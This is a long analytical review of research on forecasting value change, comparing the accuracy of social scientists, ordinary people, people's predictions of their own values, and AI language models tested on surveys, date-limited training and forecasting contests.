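The largest test of experts produced poor results. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) gave teams of social scientists monthly American data from January 2017 to March 2020 and asked them to predict the next twelve months for whichever of twelve measures they chose. Six of the measures were life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each party, and political polarisation. The other six measured explicit bias, which people report themselves, and implicit bias, which researchers infer indirectly, in attitudes towards Asian Americans, attitudes towards African Americans, and the association of particular careers with men or women.

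In May 2020, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. The Collaborative then gave teams six more months of data and ran a second tournament that November, in which 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts. For comparison, 802 members of the public made forecasts from the same data the scientists saw in the first tournament. The comparison also included three simple statistical methods: one used the historical average, one continued the series with random steps like those in the past, and one extended a straight line.

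To compare errors across different scales, the Collaborative divided each forecast's average error by the typical error, on historical data, of the simple rule of predicting that next month will be the same as this month. If the rule was usually wrong by 2 points and a scientist by 3, the score is 1.5. In the first tournament, the scientists' average score was above 1 in nine of the twelve domains. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scientists, because they were forecasting up to a year ahead during a pandemic, while the rule was tested on predictions one month ahead in ordinary times.

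The comparison with the public is fairer, because everyone faced the same pandemic. Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than people with no training. They did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and both measures of gender and careers, but the evidence of a difference was substantial only for life satisfaction. The public's average forecast was closer to the truth for openly reported bias against African Americans.

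The simple statistical methods were also hard to beat. In the first tournament, the scientists were significantly more accurate than all three methods in only one of the twelve domains, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the other eleven, at least one method did about as well as the scientists or better. A policymaker could usually have relied on a simple method without losing accuracy, but would not have known in advance which one to use.

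The scientists did better in the second tournament. They beat all three simple methods in five domains, all of them measures of bias: explicit and implicit bias against both African and Asian Americans, and implicit bias about gender and careers. For explicit bias against African Americans, each simple method's error was more than twice the scientists'. But for political polarisation, the scientists' errors were about twice those of a straight-line forecast.

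Of the twelve measures, racial and gender bias are the closest to values, though they are still attitudes towards particular groups. The scientists' success in predicting them in the second tournament is therefore more encouraging than the overall result. Timing may explain this success. The first forecasts were due in the month police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and the teams' data ended in March. By November the scientists could see how racial attitudes had responded to the protests, while a method such as the historical average still gave most weight to earlier years. If so, they were better at recognising a change that had already happened than at foreseeing it.

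Scientists were more accurate if they had expertise in the domain, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament also won in the second, so luck may explain some of the wins. PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023) reports on a parallel study of psychological scientists, whose predictions also had shortcomings. The researcher it quotes argues that these scientists should still advise governments, partly because they were more aware of how uncertain their predictions were.

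Someone who can explain one change may still be unable to predict the next. A psychologist may know that disease makes people warier of outsiders, but a forecast also requires knowing how large this effect will be, how soon it will fade and what else will happen that year. Teams in the tournaments had to predict the combined effect of all these factors as a number for each month.

The tournaments also tested experts over only twelve months, when knowledge of values is least useful. A lasting shift of half a point a year barely shows up in twelve monthly figures, but it adds up to 10 points in twenty years. Strimling and colleagues' results fit this. Their model made larger errors over eight years than over two, but its lead over a forecast of no change also grew, from 0.4 to 2.2 points of typical error. Unforeseen discoveries make distant forecasts less accurate, as Popper's argument implies,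 but understanding a slow trend may still improve a distant forecast more than a near one.

### Trends and reversals

Every method that has done well on slow trends assumes that the future will resemble the past in some way. A straight line assumes that opinion will keep moving in the same direction. Generational replacement assumes that people keep their values. The argument model assumes that a moral opinion's argument advantage is fixed, so apart from noise, it can only predict that the opinion will rise or fall forever, not that it will spread for thirty years and then decline.

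When a trend reverses, extrapolating it can be less accurate than predicting no change. Suppose support for a norm is 50% and its logit rises by 0.05 a year. Extending that trend for twenty years gives a forecast of 73%. If the logit instead rises for ten years and then falls at the same rate for ten, support ends back at 50%. The trend forecast is then 23 points too high, while a forecast of no change is exactly right.

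In the GSS check, reversals among 63 opinions over at most eight years were too rare to spoil forecasts based on past trends. The check does not establish how common reversals are over fifty years or in other countries. Its questions were also not a random sample of moral issues, because they had to be in the 2018 survey and to have been asked often enough before then for researchers to estimate a trend. This favours long-debated issues and leaves out any that a new technology had just raised.

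Strimling and colleagues accept that court rulings and politicians' statements also move opinion, but they expect those effects to be temporary and the steady influence of arguments to prevail in the long run. That may be true of a single speech, but it is less convincing for an event that changes which arguments people can make. Contraception, for example, weakened one of the main arguments that sex outside marriage is harmful. Such a change could start a new trend or reverse an old one.

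Generational data can sometimes give early warning that support for a value may fall. If the youngest adults start to value something less than people ten years older do, overall support may still rise for years as the oldest and least supportive generation dies. A forecaster who split the data by age would see the possible reversal during that time. The same pattern could also mean that people acquire the value in their thirties, so the warning would often be a false alarm.

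### Forecasts conditional on a technology

Hardly any of these forecasts would help someone decide whether to adopt a technology. None of the 905 forecasts in the two tournaments, the 102 forecasts of moral opinion or the 1998 questions about 2025 was conditional on adopting one. The tournament organisers chose subjects that theory linked to the pandemic, so the scientists had to think about the effects of a shock. But the organisers asked only what would happen with the pandemic, not what would have happened without it.

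The Pittsburgh project is the exception, because it asked what twenty particular technologies would do to values. Baier recognised that this question requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. He held that something makes a favourable difference to a person's life if the life goes better than it would have gone without it. The writer Alvin Toffler, who introduced the book, expected a profession of "value-impact forecasters" to develop and review important technological decisions in advance. But the book's editors admitted that they lacked even the terminology to record a group's values, and without a measurement at the start, nobody could score the forecasts in 2000.

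So none of these forecasts was both conditional and scored. Researchers could fill this gap more easily now than Baier and Rescher could. When a technology is due to reach some regions before others, forecasters could publish in advance how much they expect it to change answers to a particular survey question. Economists could then estimate the actual effect, as they did for Brazilian television, and compare it with the forecast. A suitable baseline would be a forecast of no effect, since many technologies probably don't change most values.

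The argument model could also be used to forecast opinion with and without a new technology. When a technology raises a new moral question, there is no past trend to extend, but researchers can still ask people which arguments apply. They could describe the technology to half of a group and see whether that half ticks different arguments. Suppose an opinion has 50% support and an argument advantage of 0.10, and the technology would raise the advantage to 0.20. With the constants fitted to the data up to 2010, support after twenty years would be about 66% without the technology and 75% with it, a difference of 9 or 10 points. This assumes that people can tell which arguments would still apply once the technology was part of ordinary life, and people who had never encountered it might not think of the arguments that would matter most.

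## How well people predict changes in their own values

Someone deciding whether to have a child, emigrate or retrain also needs to predict how values will change, but only their own. People may do this poorly even though they know themselves better than any pollster does. They generally expect to change less over the next ten years than older people say they changed over the same stretch of life. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap is due to error.

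### The end of history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied personality, values and preferences. They recruited most participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness. For the test on values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten of Schwartz's basic values, such as security and hedonism. They were then randomly assigned to rate the same values either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. Each person's change score was the average difference between their two sets of ratings, ignoring direction.

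The researchers compared the predictions of people at one age with the memories of people ten years older. For example, 28-year-olds and 38-year-olds both described the decade between 28 and 38. The researchers made this comparison for every ten-year span from 18–28 to 58–68.

People expected their values to change less over the next decade than people ten years older remembered theirs changing over the past decade. The gap was wider for values (a regression coefficient of −0.46) than for personality (−0.14) or preferences (−0.19). It narrowed with age but was still −0.34 in the oldest group. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the *end of history illusion*, because people of all ages seem to think they have recently become the person they will remain. They suggest that people like their present values too much to want to lose them, or find change hard to imagine and so assume it is unlikely.

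The illusion could lead to bad decisions. In a smaller study of 170 people, one group said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Another group said they would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, thinks this comparison is unfair because the second group had ten years to hear the band's later albums and perhaps to tire of its concerts.

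### Faulty memories and cautious guesses

Jarrett's main objection is that the study did not follow anyone over time. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, even an accurate prediction of future change will look too small compared with the change they remember.

Quoidbach and colleagues checked whether people remember past personality change accurately, using a survey that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. They measured how closely pairs of personality scores agreed, with higher agreement meaning less change. Agreement was 0.52 between the survey's two tests, 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore remembered the amount of change about right, although the survey used a different personality test from the researchers' own study. The researchers did not run this check for values, where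 the gap between remembered and predicted change was widest.

Memory is less reliable on other subjects. Prati and Senik (2022) compared how satisfied more than 60,000 people remembered being with their lives to what they had said at the time, and found that people who are happy now tend to think they have become happier. Something similar could happen with values if people who are proud of their present values like to think their old ones were worse.

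Another problem is that people may expect their values to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 5 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5, which the study would record as predicting no change, even though she is certain her rating will move two points.

Berreby reports that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a similar point about the test on preferences, which asked people whether five things, including their favourite food and their best friend, would be the same in ten years. If each has a 40% chance of changing, "the same" is the best answer to every question, but on average two of the five things will change. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two categories. On the full scale, the coefficient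 shrinks from −0.19 to −0.06. It is still statistically significant, but much of the original gap seems to come from ignoring how unsure people were.

To deal with this problem for personality, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person". They still expected less change than they remembered. This is good evidence that the illusion is not just caution about predicting specific changes, but they were not asked specifically about values.

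The comparison across ages also depends on one decade being much like the next. The 38-year-olds were remembering roughly 2002 to 2012, which included a financial crisis, while the 28-year-olds were predicting 2012 to 2022. If crises change people's values, 28-year-olds who expected a quieter decade could reasonably have predicted less change.

### Following people over time

A better test records people's predictions and later compares them with how much those people actually changed. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) did this for personality, values and performance. On average, people underestimated how much they would change, as the illusion implies. But they also underestimated how much they had already changed, whereas critics of memory-based studies had suspected that people overestimate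 it. If this is generally true, comparing predictions with memories makes the illusion look smaller than it is.

Random variation in people's answers could account for part of this result. Suppose a man's values never change, but on any day he is equally likely to rate honesty at 5 or 6. His ratings in two surveys ten years apart will differ by a point half the time, so the average measured change will be half a point. If someone asks him to predict his future rating, he will probably repeat that day's rating. He will then seem to underestimate how much his values change, even though they stay the same.

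Molouki and colleagues' other main finding is harder to explain by random variation. People mostly failed to predict changes for the worse, so they expected too much improvement. Random variation moves ratings up as often as down, so it should not create a bias in one direction. This may be the more serious error for anyone facing a large decision, because they overlook the changes they would most want to be warned about.

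People also predict combinations of value changes that seldom occur. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, asked 124 British students to rate values in their past, present and future. Those asked about helpfulness, equality, wealth and power expected to care more about all of them. When researchers have tracked real changes, helpfulness and equality have usually gained importance as wealth and power lost it, or the reverse. The students also expected wealth and power to gain about as much importance in future as they thought these values had gained in the past, so they showed no end of history illusion for them. The study did not specify how far away "the future" was.

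People who underestimate how much personality changes don't necessarily underestimate how much values change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared the answers with surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans rated personality as more stable than almost anything else, but in the surveys it changed as much as many other characteristics. The Americans were more accurate about churchgoing, which they expected to change relatively little, and average attendance was almost the same at 90 as at 15. The importance of religion is one of the closest to a value of the 32 characteristics in the surveys, and its average changed least with age. But the average can stay the same if some people become more religious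 and others become less so.

### Predicting feelings

Many people make large decisions by predicting how they will feel afterwards, which psychologists call *affective forecasting*. *Impact bias* is the tendency to expect an event to affect one's feelings more strongly, or for longer, than it does. The end of history illusion is almost the reverse, because people underestimate how much they will change, but the same person could make both mistakes. A man might expect a divorce to make him miserable for years, yet not expect it to change what he wants from a marriage.

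Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, tested long-range forecasts of life satisfaction, which is close to a feeling. In three surveys about nine years apart, 2,390 American adults rated their lives from 0 to 10. In the second survey, they also rated how they remembered their lives ten years earlier and how they expected them to be ten years later. The prediction and the outcome were measured with nearly the same question about life overall. This matters because someone asked how a divorce will make them feel may think only of the divorce, and then look mistaken when a researcher later asks about life in general.

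On average, people remembered an improvement of 0.53 points since the earlier period, but their ratings had risen by only 0.07. They expected a further improvement of 0.22 points, but their ratings then fell by 0.04. Younger adults expected too much improvement, while people over 60 expected too much decline.

Harris and Busseri found that 37.7% of people were accurate, 35.9% expected too little change, and 26.4% expected too much. They conclude that, contrary to the illusion, most people were either accurate or expected too much change. That is true, but expecting too little was still the more common mistake.

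We can also use the published averages and correlations to compare people's forecasts with simpler ones. The table shows each forecast's typical error in predicting a person's rating in the third survey.

| Forecast of a person's satisfaction in the third survey | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Their own forecast in the second survey | 1.82 |
| Their rating in the first survey, about eighteen years before | 1.58 |
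| The average rating of everyone in the second survey | 1.56 |
| Their own rating in the second survey | 1.46 |

People's own forecasts were the least accurate. Guessing the average for every participant would have predicted their later satisfaction better than their own forecasts did. Adding a person's forecast to their current satisfaction explains less than one extra percentage point of the variation in later satisfaction.

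These are forecasts of satisfaction, and a person could come to value family more than work without becoming more or less satisfied. The result still casts doubt on whether knowing oneself well is enough to make good long-range forecasts.

### Life events and values

In most of this research, people forecast how their values will change over time. Someone choosing whether to emigrate needs a conditional forecast, of how their values would change if they left or if they stayed. Judging the accuracy of that forecast requires knowing how life events affect values.

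Some events seem to change people's values. Van de Poel cites studies in which adults' values changed after migration. Foad and colleagues cite a study that followed students through college and found that they moved away from extrinsic values, such as wealth and status. But the students were also getting older, so estimating the effect of college would require comparing them with people of the same age who did not go.

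Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed people through smaller events. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants completed seven surveys about 52 preferences. Many concerned things like food, but some were closer to values, such as helping others at personal cost. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again in the next survey.

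Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way, 17.5% met this criterion. The share would be 45.7% with a two-point threshold and 6.6% with a four-point threshold. So whether new experiences "often" change people's preferences depends heavily on the threshold.

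None of these figures isolates the effect of the events, because some ratings would have changed anyway. For instance, if equally large shifts followed 10% of cancelled plans, the events would account for only 7.5 of the 17.5 percentage points. The study recorded which plans fell through, so researchers could make this comparison, but the published estimate leaves those plans out. Two weeks is also too short to show that a change lasted. The participants may not be typical either, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

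Participants also forecast their own ratings for each later survey. With these data, researchers can test for *projection bias*, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. If people have this bias, their forecasts should change less from survey to survey than their actual ratings do.

### Asking people who have already chosen

Someone could ask parents what parenthood is like instead of imagining it. The evidence on satisfaction gives this approach some support, since the average of other people's present ratings predicted a person's future satisfaction better than their own forecast did. In Quoidbach and colleagues' study of personality, too, older people's memories gave a better idea of how much people change than younger people's predictions did.

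Asking parents what they value now is probably more reliable than asking how much parenthood changed them. Harris and Busseri's participants remembered over seven times as much improvement in their lives as their earlier ratings showed, and parents could similarly exaggerate how much their values have changed.

Even accurate reports of changed values need a comparison group to show how much of the change a choice caused. Suppose parents' average rating of security rises from 4 to 5.5 in the five years after a first child, while the rating of similar people without children rises from 4 to 5. Parenthood would account for only half a point of the increase. Most parents also wanted children, so their values might change differently from those of someone who is unsure. That person may learn more from people who were equally unsure and had children. An average can also hide changes in opposite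 directions, so it helps to hear from several parents rather than one.

Asking people who have already made a choice works less well when the choice has since changed. In 1970, a young woman who asked her mother how marriage had affected her ambitions would have heard about marriage before the pill and legal abortion. The method fails when nobody has had the experience yet. The first people to use a new technology for twenty years cannot ask anyone how doing so changed their values, and an AI system able to draw on millions of people's reports would have no reports of that experience either. Imagination may not help them much if the experience is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative, meaning that people cannot know what it is like without having it and that it may change what they care about. They could still ask people who have lived with the most similar existing technology,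 but they would have to guess which similarities matter.

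## Tests of AI systems as forecasters of values

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text, including decades of news and research about public opinion. In principle, this could make them good at forecasting how a society's values will change. Few researchers have tested this directly, and many of the tests are hard to interpret because the models' training text may contain the answers.

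### Forecasting the General Social Survey

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on questions from the GSS. It is a working paper by a single author, who describes his analyses as exploratory. In the main test, he asked GPT-3.5 to predict, starting from the 2010 results, what share of Americans would give the more liberal answer to each of 16 questions in 2024. Half of the questions are shown here.

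| Answer | 2010 | Predicted for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Abortion should be allowed for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Premarital sex is not wrong at all | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Too little is spent on racial issues | 34% | 37% | 51% |
| Too little is spent on health | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |
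| Women are suited to politics | 79% | 81% | 82% |

The model's predictions for the 16 questions were off by 6.4 points on average. Repeating the 2010 figures gave an average error of 9.2 points, 1.44 times as large. The paper's introduction claims a larger advantage of 2.2 times over standard time-series methods. That figure may come from a different comparison, but the question-by-question results support only the 1.44 figure.

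On 14 of the 16 questions, the model predicted a change of just two or three points, although the average actual change was about nine. The exceptions were the questions on marijuana and health spending. Without those two, the model's average error would still have been 6.4 points, but the baseline's would have fallen to 8.1.

Ghenis reports that the model got the direction of change right in 94% of cases (15 out of 16). His table marks two cases as wrong, but one of these is the share of people who call themselves liberal, which was 29% in both years, so there was no change to predict. Of the 15 figures that did change, 13 rose. Someone who predicted that every answer would become more liberal would have been right 13 times, compared with 14 for the model.

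The questions also vary in how closely they measure values. Most ask for opinions on particular issues, and trust in other people is largely a belief about how they behave rather than a value.

The argument model that Strimling and colleagues developed reduced typical error by about a third over eight years, compared with a forecast of no change. GPT-3.5 reduced it by 29% over fourteen years by the same measure, but the comparison is rough because the questions and periods differed. GPT-3.5's training text also ran to September 2021, so it could have included reports on the first eleven of those fourteen years.

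Ghenis therefore ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, before interviewing for the 2024 survey began. The model predicted that 69% of Americans would say that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all", with a 90% interval of 66% to 72%. The survey found 55%, down from 62% in 2021. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 7 points, half of GPT-4o's error. GPT-4o's prediction was close to a simple extrapolation, since a straight line through the figures for 2010 and 2021 reaches about 67% in 2024.

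Part of the fall may come from a change in how the GSS is conducted. Its interviewers worked face to face for decades, but the 2021 survey mixed several methods, and by Ghenis's account the 2022 and 2024 surveys were mainly online, where people may answer sensitive questions more frankly. This probably doesn't explain most of the fall, because support was still 61% in 2022 and dropped 6 points by 2024, when the survey used similar methods. Ghenis also notes that Gallup's separate polling shows a similar softening.

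A forecaster looking at differences between generations would not have expected support to fall. In 2021, people under 30 were the most accepting age group, at 79%, and people over 65 the least, at 53%. Support then fell by 7 to 10 points in every age group, including 10 points among the youngest. Generational replacement is too slow to explain this, so if the fall is real, many people must have changed their minds.

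Ghenis thinks the fall may be short-term noise in a rise that has lasted 48 years. He may be right, but if forecasters count every rise as part of the trend and dismiss any fall as noise, no survey result could count against their forecasts. He also published GPT-4o's longer-term forecasts so that people can check them later. In those forecasts, acceptance recovers to 66% by 2030 and reaches 80% by 2100.

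The uncertainty ranges on these forecasts are not very credible. In a test on 17 questions from 2021 to 2024, GPT-4o's 80% intervals contained the actual result only 59% of the time, so Ghenis widened them by 21%. The widened range for same-sex relations is 22 points in both 2050 and 2100, even though 2100 is fifty years further away. The range for support for legal marijuana in 2050 extends to 103%, which is impossible.

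### Recalling an outcome instead of predicting it

Researchers call the problem with the GPT-3.5 test *leakage* or *lookahead bias*. If a model's training text includes the outcome, the model can reproduce it without any ability to forecast. Leakage can also be indirect. Even if the training text doesn't include the 2024 survey, a mention that same-sex marriage became legal across the United States in 2015 will help the model "predict" opinion after 2010.

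Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. Ghenis told GPT-4o that it was a social scientist in 2021, but an instruction cannot remove what a model has learned. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a study in which models were asked to pretend not to know an outcome. The study found a 52% gap in their Brier scores. A *Brier score* is the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts, so lower is better.

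Later information can also get in through web searches, because a search engine may return a page that was updated after the event even if the forecaster asks only for older pages. *Hindcast* (2026) deals with this by letting models search only a frozen archive of monthly snapshots of Reddit posts. Searching the archive improved forecasts only when people had already been discussing whatever decided the outcome. This is discouraging for long-range forecasts of values, because people may not yet be discussing the event or invention that will matter most.

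A test also goes out of date. A question about 2026 is a fair test for a model whose training text ends in 2025, but not for a later model whose training text covers 2026.

How much leakage matters depends on the task. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found that it had only a modest effect when models forecast stock returns from news, but warned that the effect varies between models and uses. *DatedGPT* (2026) found a clear effect in financial forecasting. Leakage could be worse for famous changes in values, because people have written so much about them since. A model's training data probably includes thousands of descriptions of the sexual revolution, but very few of how a particular share performed on a particular day in 1997.

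### Models trained only on text before a date

The most thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. The *DatedGPT* project trained twelve models this way, with a cutoff in each year from 2013 to 2024. When the researchers asked the 2024 model about Claude Code, a product released in 2025, it made up a wrong answer. This is reassuring, because a correct answer would have shown that later text had leaked into the training data.

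These models are small, with 1.3 billion parameters each, so a bad forecast might only show that the model was weak. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar family of chat models and describes their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what can be predicted. The gap in ability between such models and leading openly available ones is shrinking, however, and the models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) came within a few percentage points on standard benchmarks.

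Other researchers have trained models on text with much earlier cutoff dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model whose training text ends just before the First World War. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model trained only on text from before 1931. They measured how well it predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its prediction error rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

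This does not directly measure how well talkie foresees events. A sentence about NATO would surprise any model whose training text ends in 1930 because the name did not exist, even if the model could predict that Western countries would form an alliance. Talkie's direct predictions are unimpressive. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* (2026), talkie predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days in 2026. It rated a second world war as unlikely, although it named Italy and Yugoslavia, and China and Japan, as possible flashpoints.

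Models trained on text with a strict cutoff date can still pick up later information. Levine and colleagues describe such models as free of contamination by construction, but *A Language Model from 1913* notes that talkie correctly identifies the American president in 1936. According to The Decoder, this can happen because a book from 1925 may have a preface added in 1960, or a library catalogue may give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues also used a present-day AI system to judge talkie's answers while training it to follow instructions, which could have passed on some present-day assumptions.

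To be useful for forecasting values, a model trained on text up to 1930 should also give a fair picture of what people thought then. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent English-language settings from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they gave to the right answers. Commercial models did better when the models had to write their own answers, but no model was fully persuasive at representing the past.

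Developers have mostly tested date-limited models on finance, general knowledge and historical events, but the same models would allow a better version of Ghenis's test. Some families of models already include one with a cutoff in every year from 2000 to 2024. Researchers could ask a model whose text ends in 2010 to forecast the 2024 GSS, then repeat this with other cutoff years. They would need to include questions where opinion reversed, since a model that only extends trends would do well on the others.

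### ProgressGym

An earlier project, *ProgressGym*, tried to cover far longer periods. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, who presented it in 2024, adapted Meta's Llama 3 models using texts from 1221 to 2022. They produced two models for each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of that century. Qiu and colleagues worry that AI systems trained on present-day preferences could entrench today's moral mistakes, and they want systems that can anticipate moral progress instead.

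Thousands of questions measure each model's values on 19 dimensions. Some questions pose dilemmas between rules, such as not deceiving people and not causing pain. Others measure how much weight the model gives to considerations such as fairness and purity, or whether its outlook is closer to traditional or modern views. Each model gets a list of 19 numbers, and the similarity between two models is how closely their lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

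In the task called PG-Predict, an AI system receives information about people's preferences one century at a time and tries to get ahead of them. Let *s*(*k*, *n*) be the similarity between the values of century *k* and the system's values at step *n*. The score is

*U* = Σ over *n* of Σ over *m* of [the largest *s*(*k*, *n*) with *k* ≥ *m*].

The calculation gives a higher score for resembling later centuries than for resembling earlier ones. For each step, it takes the system's highest similarity to any of the centuries, then to any except the first, and so on until only the last century remains, and adds up these values. With three centuries, if the system's similarity to them is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in order, the highest value is 0.9 each time, so the step scores 2.7. If the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the step scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4.

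This scoring does not check whether the system gets the timing right. A system that held 21st-century values from the first step would get the highest score, even though it would badly mispredict what people valued in 1500. The scoring also treats later values as progress, which builds a value judgement into a test meant to measure prediction. A system that correctly foresaw a century of moral decline followed by a recovery would get no credit for predicting the decline.

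Leakage is another problem, because Llama 3 learned from modern text before the researchers adapted it, so even the 13th-century model started with a lot of information about the 21st. The historical sources also differ between centuries. Legal texts make up about 69% of the collection, but none is from before 1710. Qiu and colleagues found that religion became much less prominent in the texts after the 17th century, and connected this with the Enlightenment. Some of that decline could reflect the addition of court records and statutes, which tend to be less religious than the printed books of the 1600s.

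### Predicting surveys and experiments

Researchers have tested AI systems much more often on predicting what people think now than on predicting what they will think later. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) found that training models further on a large collection of survey results made them much better at predicting how different groups would answer. They also improved on groups, topics and survey years that the training had not covered.

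Opinion often changes little between surveys, so a model that accurately predicts the results of a new survey year shows forecasting skill only if it also beats a forecast of no change.

*Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) compared language models with random forests, an older statistical method that combines many decision trees. The random forests were slightly more accurate when they had larger sets of survey answers to learn from. But the language models needed no survey data, which could help with a question about a new technology that nobody has asked before.

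When AI models stand in for survey respondents, their answers tend to vary less than people's do, and small changes in wording can alter them. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that simple changes to how researchers ask for answers reduce both problems. They used 144 moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had judged, and 38 beliefs about family and gender roles from surveys in 32 countries. A model that reproduces the full spread of opinion would give forecasters a better starting point, but they would still have to work out how opinion will change.

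Language models can also fill gaps in old surveys. The GSS did not ask about same-sex marriage in the 1970s, but a model can learn from later surveys how answers to that question relate to answers about sex, religion and family, and then estimate what Americans would have said in 1975. This is easier than forecasting because the respondents' other answers from 1975 are available, but the estimates are harder to check because nobody can go back and ask the question. If "marriage" meant something different to people in 1975, the relationships learned from later surveys might not hold.

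Experiments are a closer match to conditional forecasts, because they measure what difference something makes. A typical experiment shows a message to a random half of the participants and compares their attitudes with the other half's. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a project at Stanford University, tests whether a language model can predict that difference. Ghenis cites a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this result shows what a model now several generations old could do.

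A high correlation means that the model is good at distinguishing large effects from small ones, but its estimates of their sizes may still be wrong. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. A legislature deciding whether to license a technology would need to know the actual sizes. Reading a message once in an experiment is also very different from using a technology every day for twenty years. An experiment can measure how people respond to a description of the contraceptive pill, but not how marrying later or having a different career because of it would change their values.

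### Forecasting contests

AI systems have become very good at forecasting other kinds of events. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, usually compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested, and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower scores are better).

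Nine months later the gap had nearly closed, and several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the typical superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

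"Indistinguishable" here means that the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the two are equally accurate. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better when they discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone can check its other objection, that ForecastBench shows the systems the current market price for some questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 entrants did worse than the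 prices they were given and that, after allowing for the number of entrants tested, none did clearly better.

Metaculus has compared people and AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knew yet, which avoids leakage. Its team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons between 2024 and 2025. In May 2026, the professionals were still ahead of every individual system.

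On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much oil would cost (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours on it. Its human opponents were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, but accepts that AI systems are now close to skilled humans.

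### From months to decades

The Metaculus Cup covers four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The benchmark's automatically generated questions are about armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, none of which measures values.

Much of the systems' skill at forecasting a few months ahead comes from finding recent information quickly. The Metaculus review reports that when one leading system lost access to web searches, its Brier score became 3.6 times as bad. The latest news may contain most of what a forecaster needs to predict next month's oil price, but it contains much less of what they need to predict attitudes to marriage in 2050. Forecasters of those attitudes also have no market price to copy.

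AI forecasters also improve by practising on old questions. Developers can give a system a snapshot of past data, score its forecasts, change the instructions and run it again, which no human forecaster can do. This works well when there are thousands of short-term questions. But the GSS began in 1972, so it covers only two full twenty-year periods that do not overlap. A developer who adjusted a system until it predicted both periods well could easily fit it to those periods without making it any better at predicting the next twenty years.

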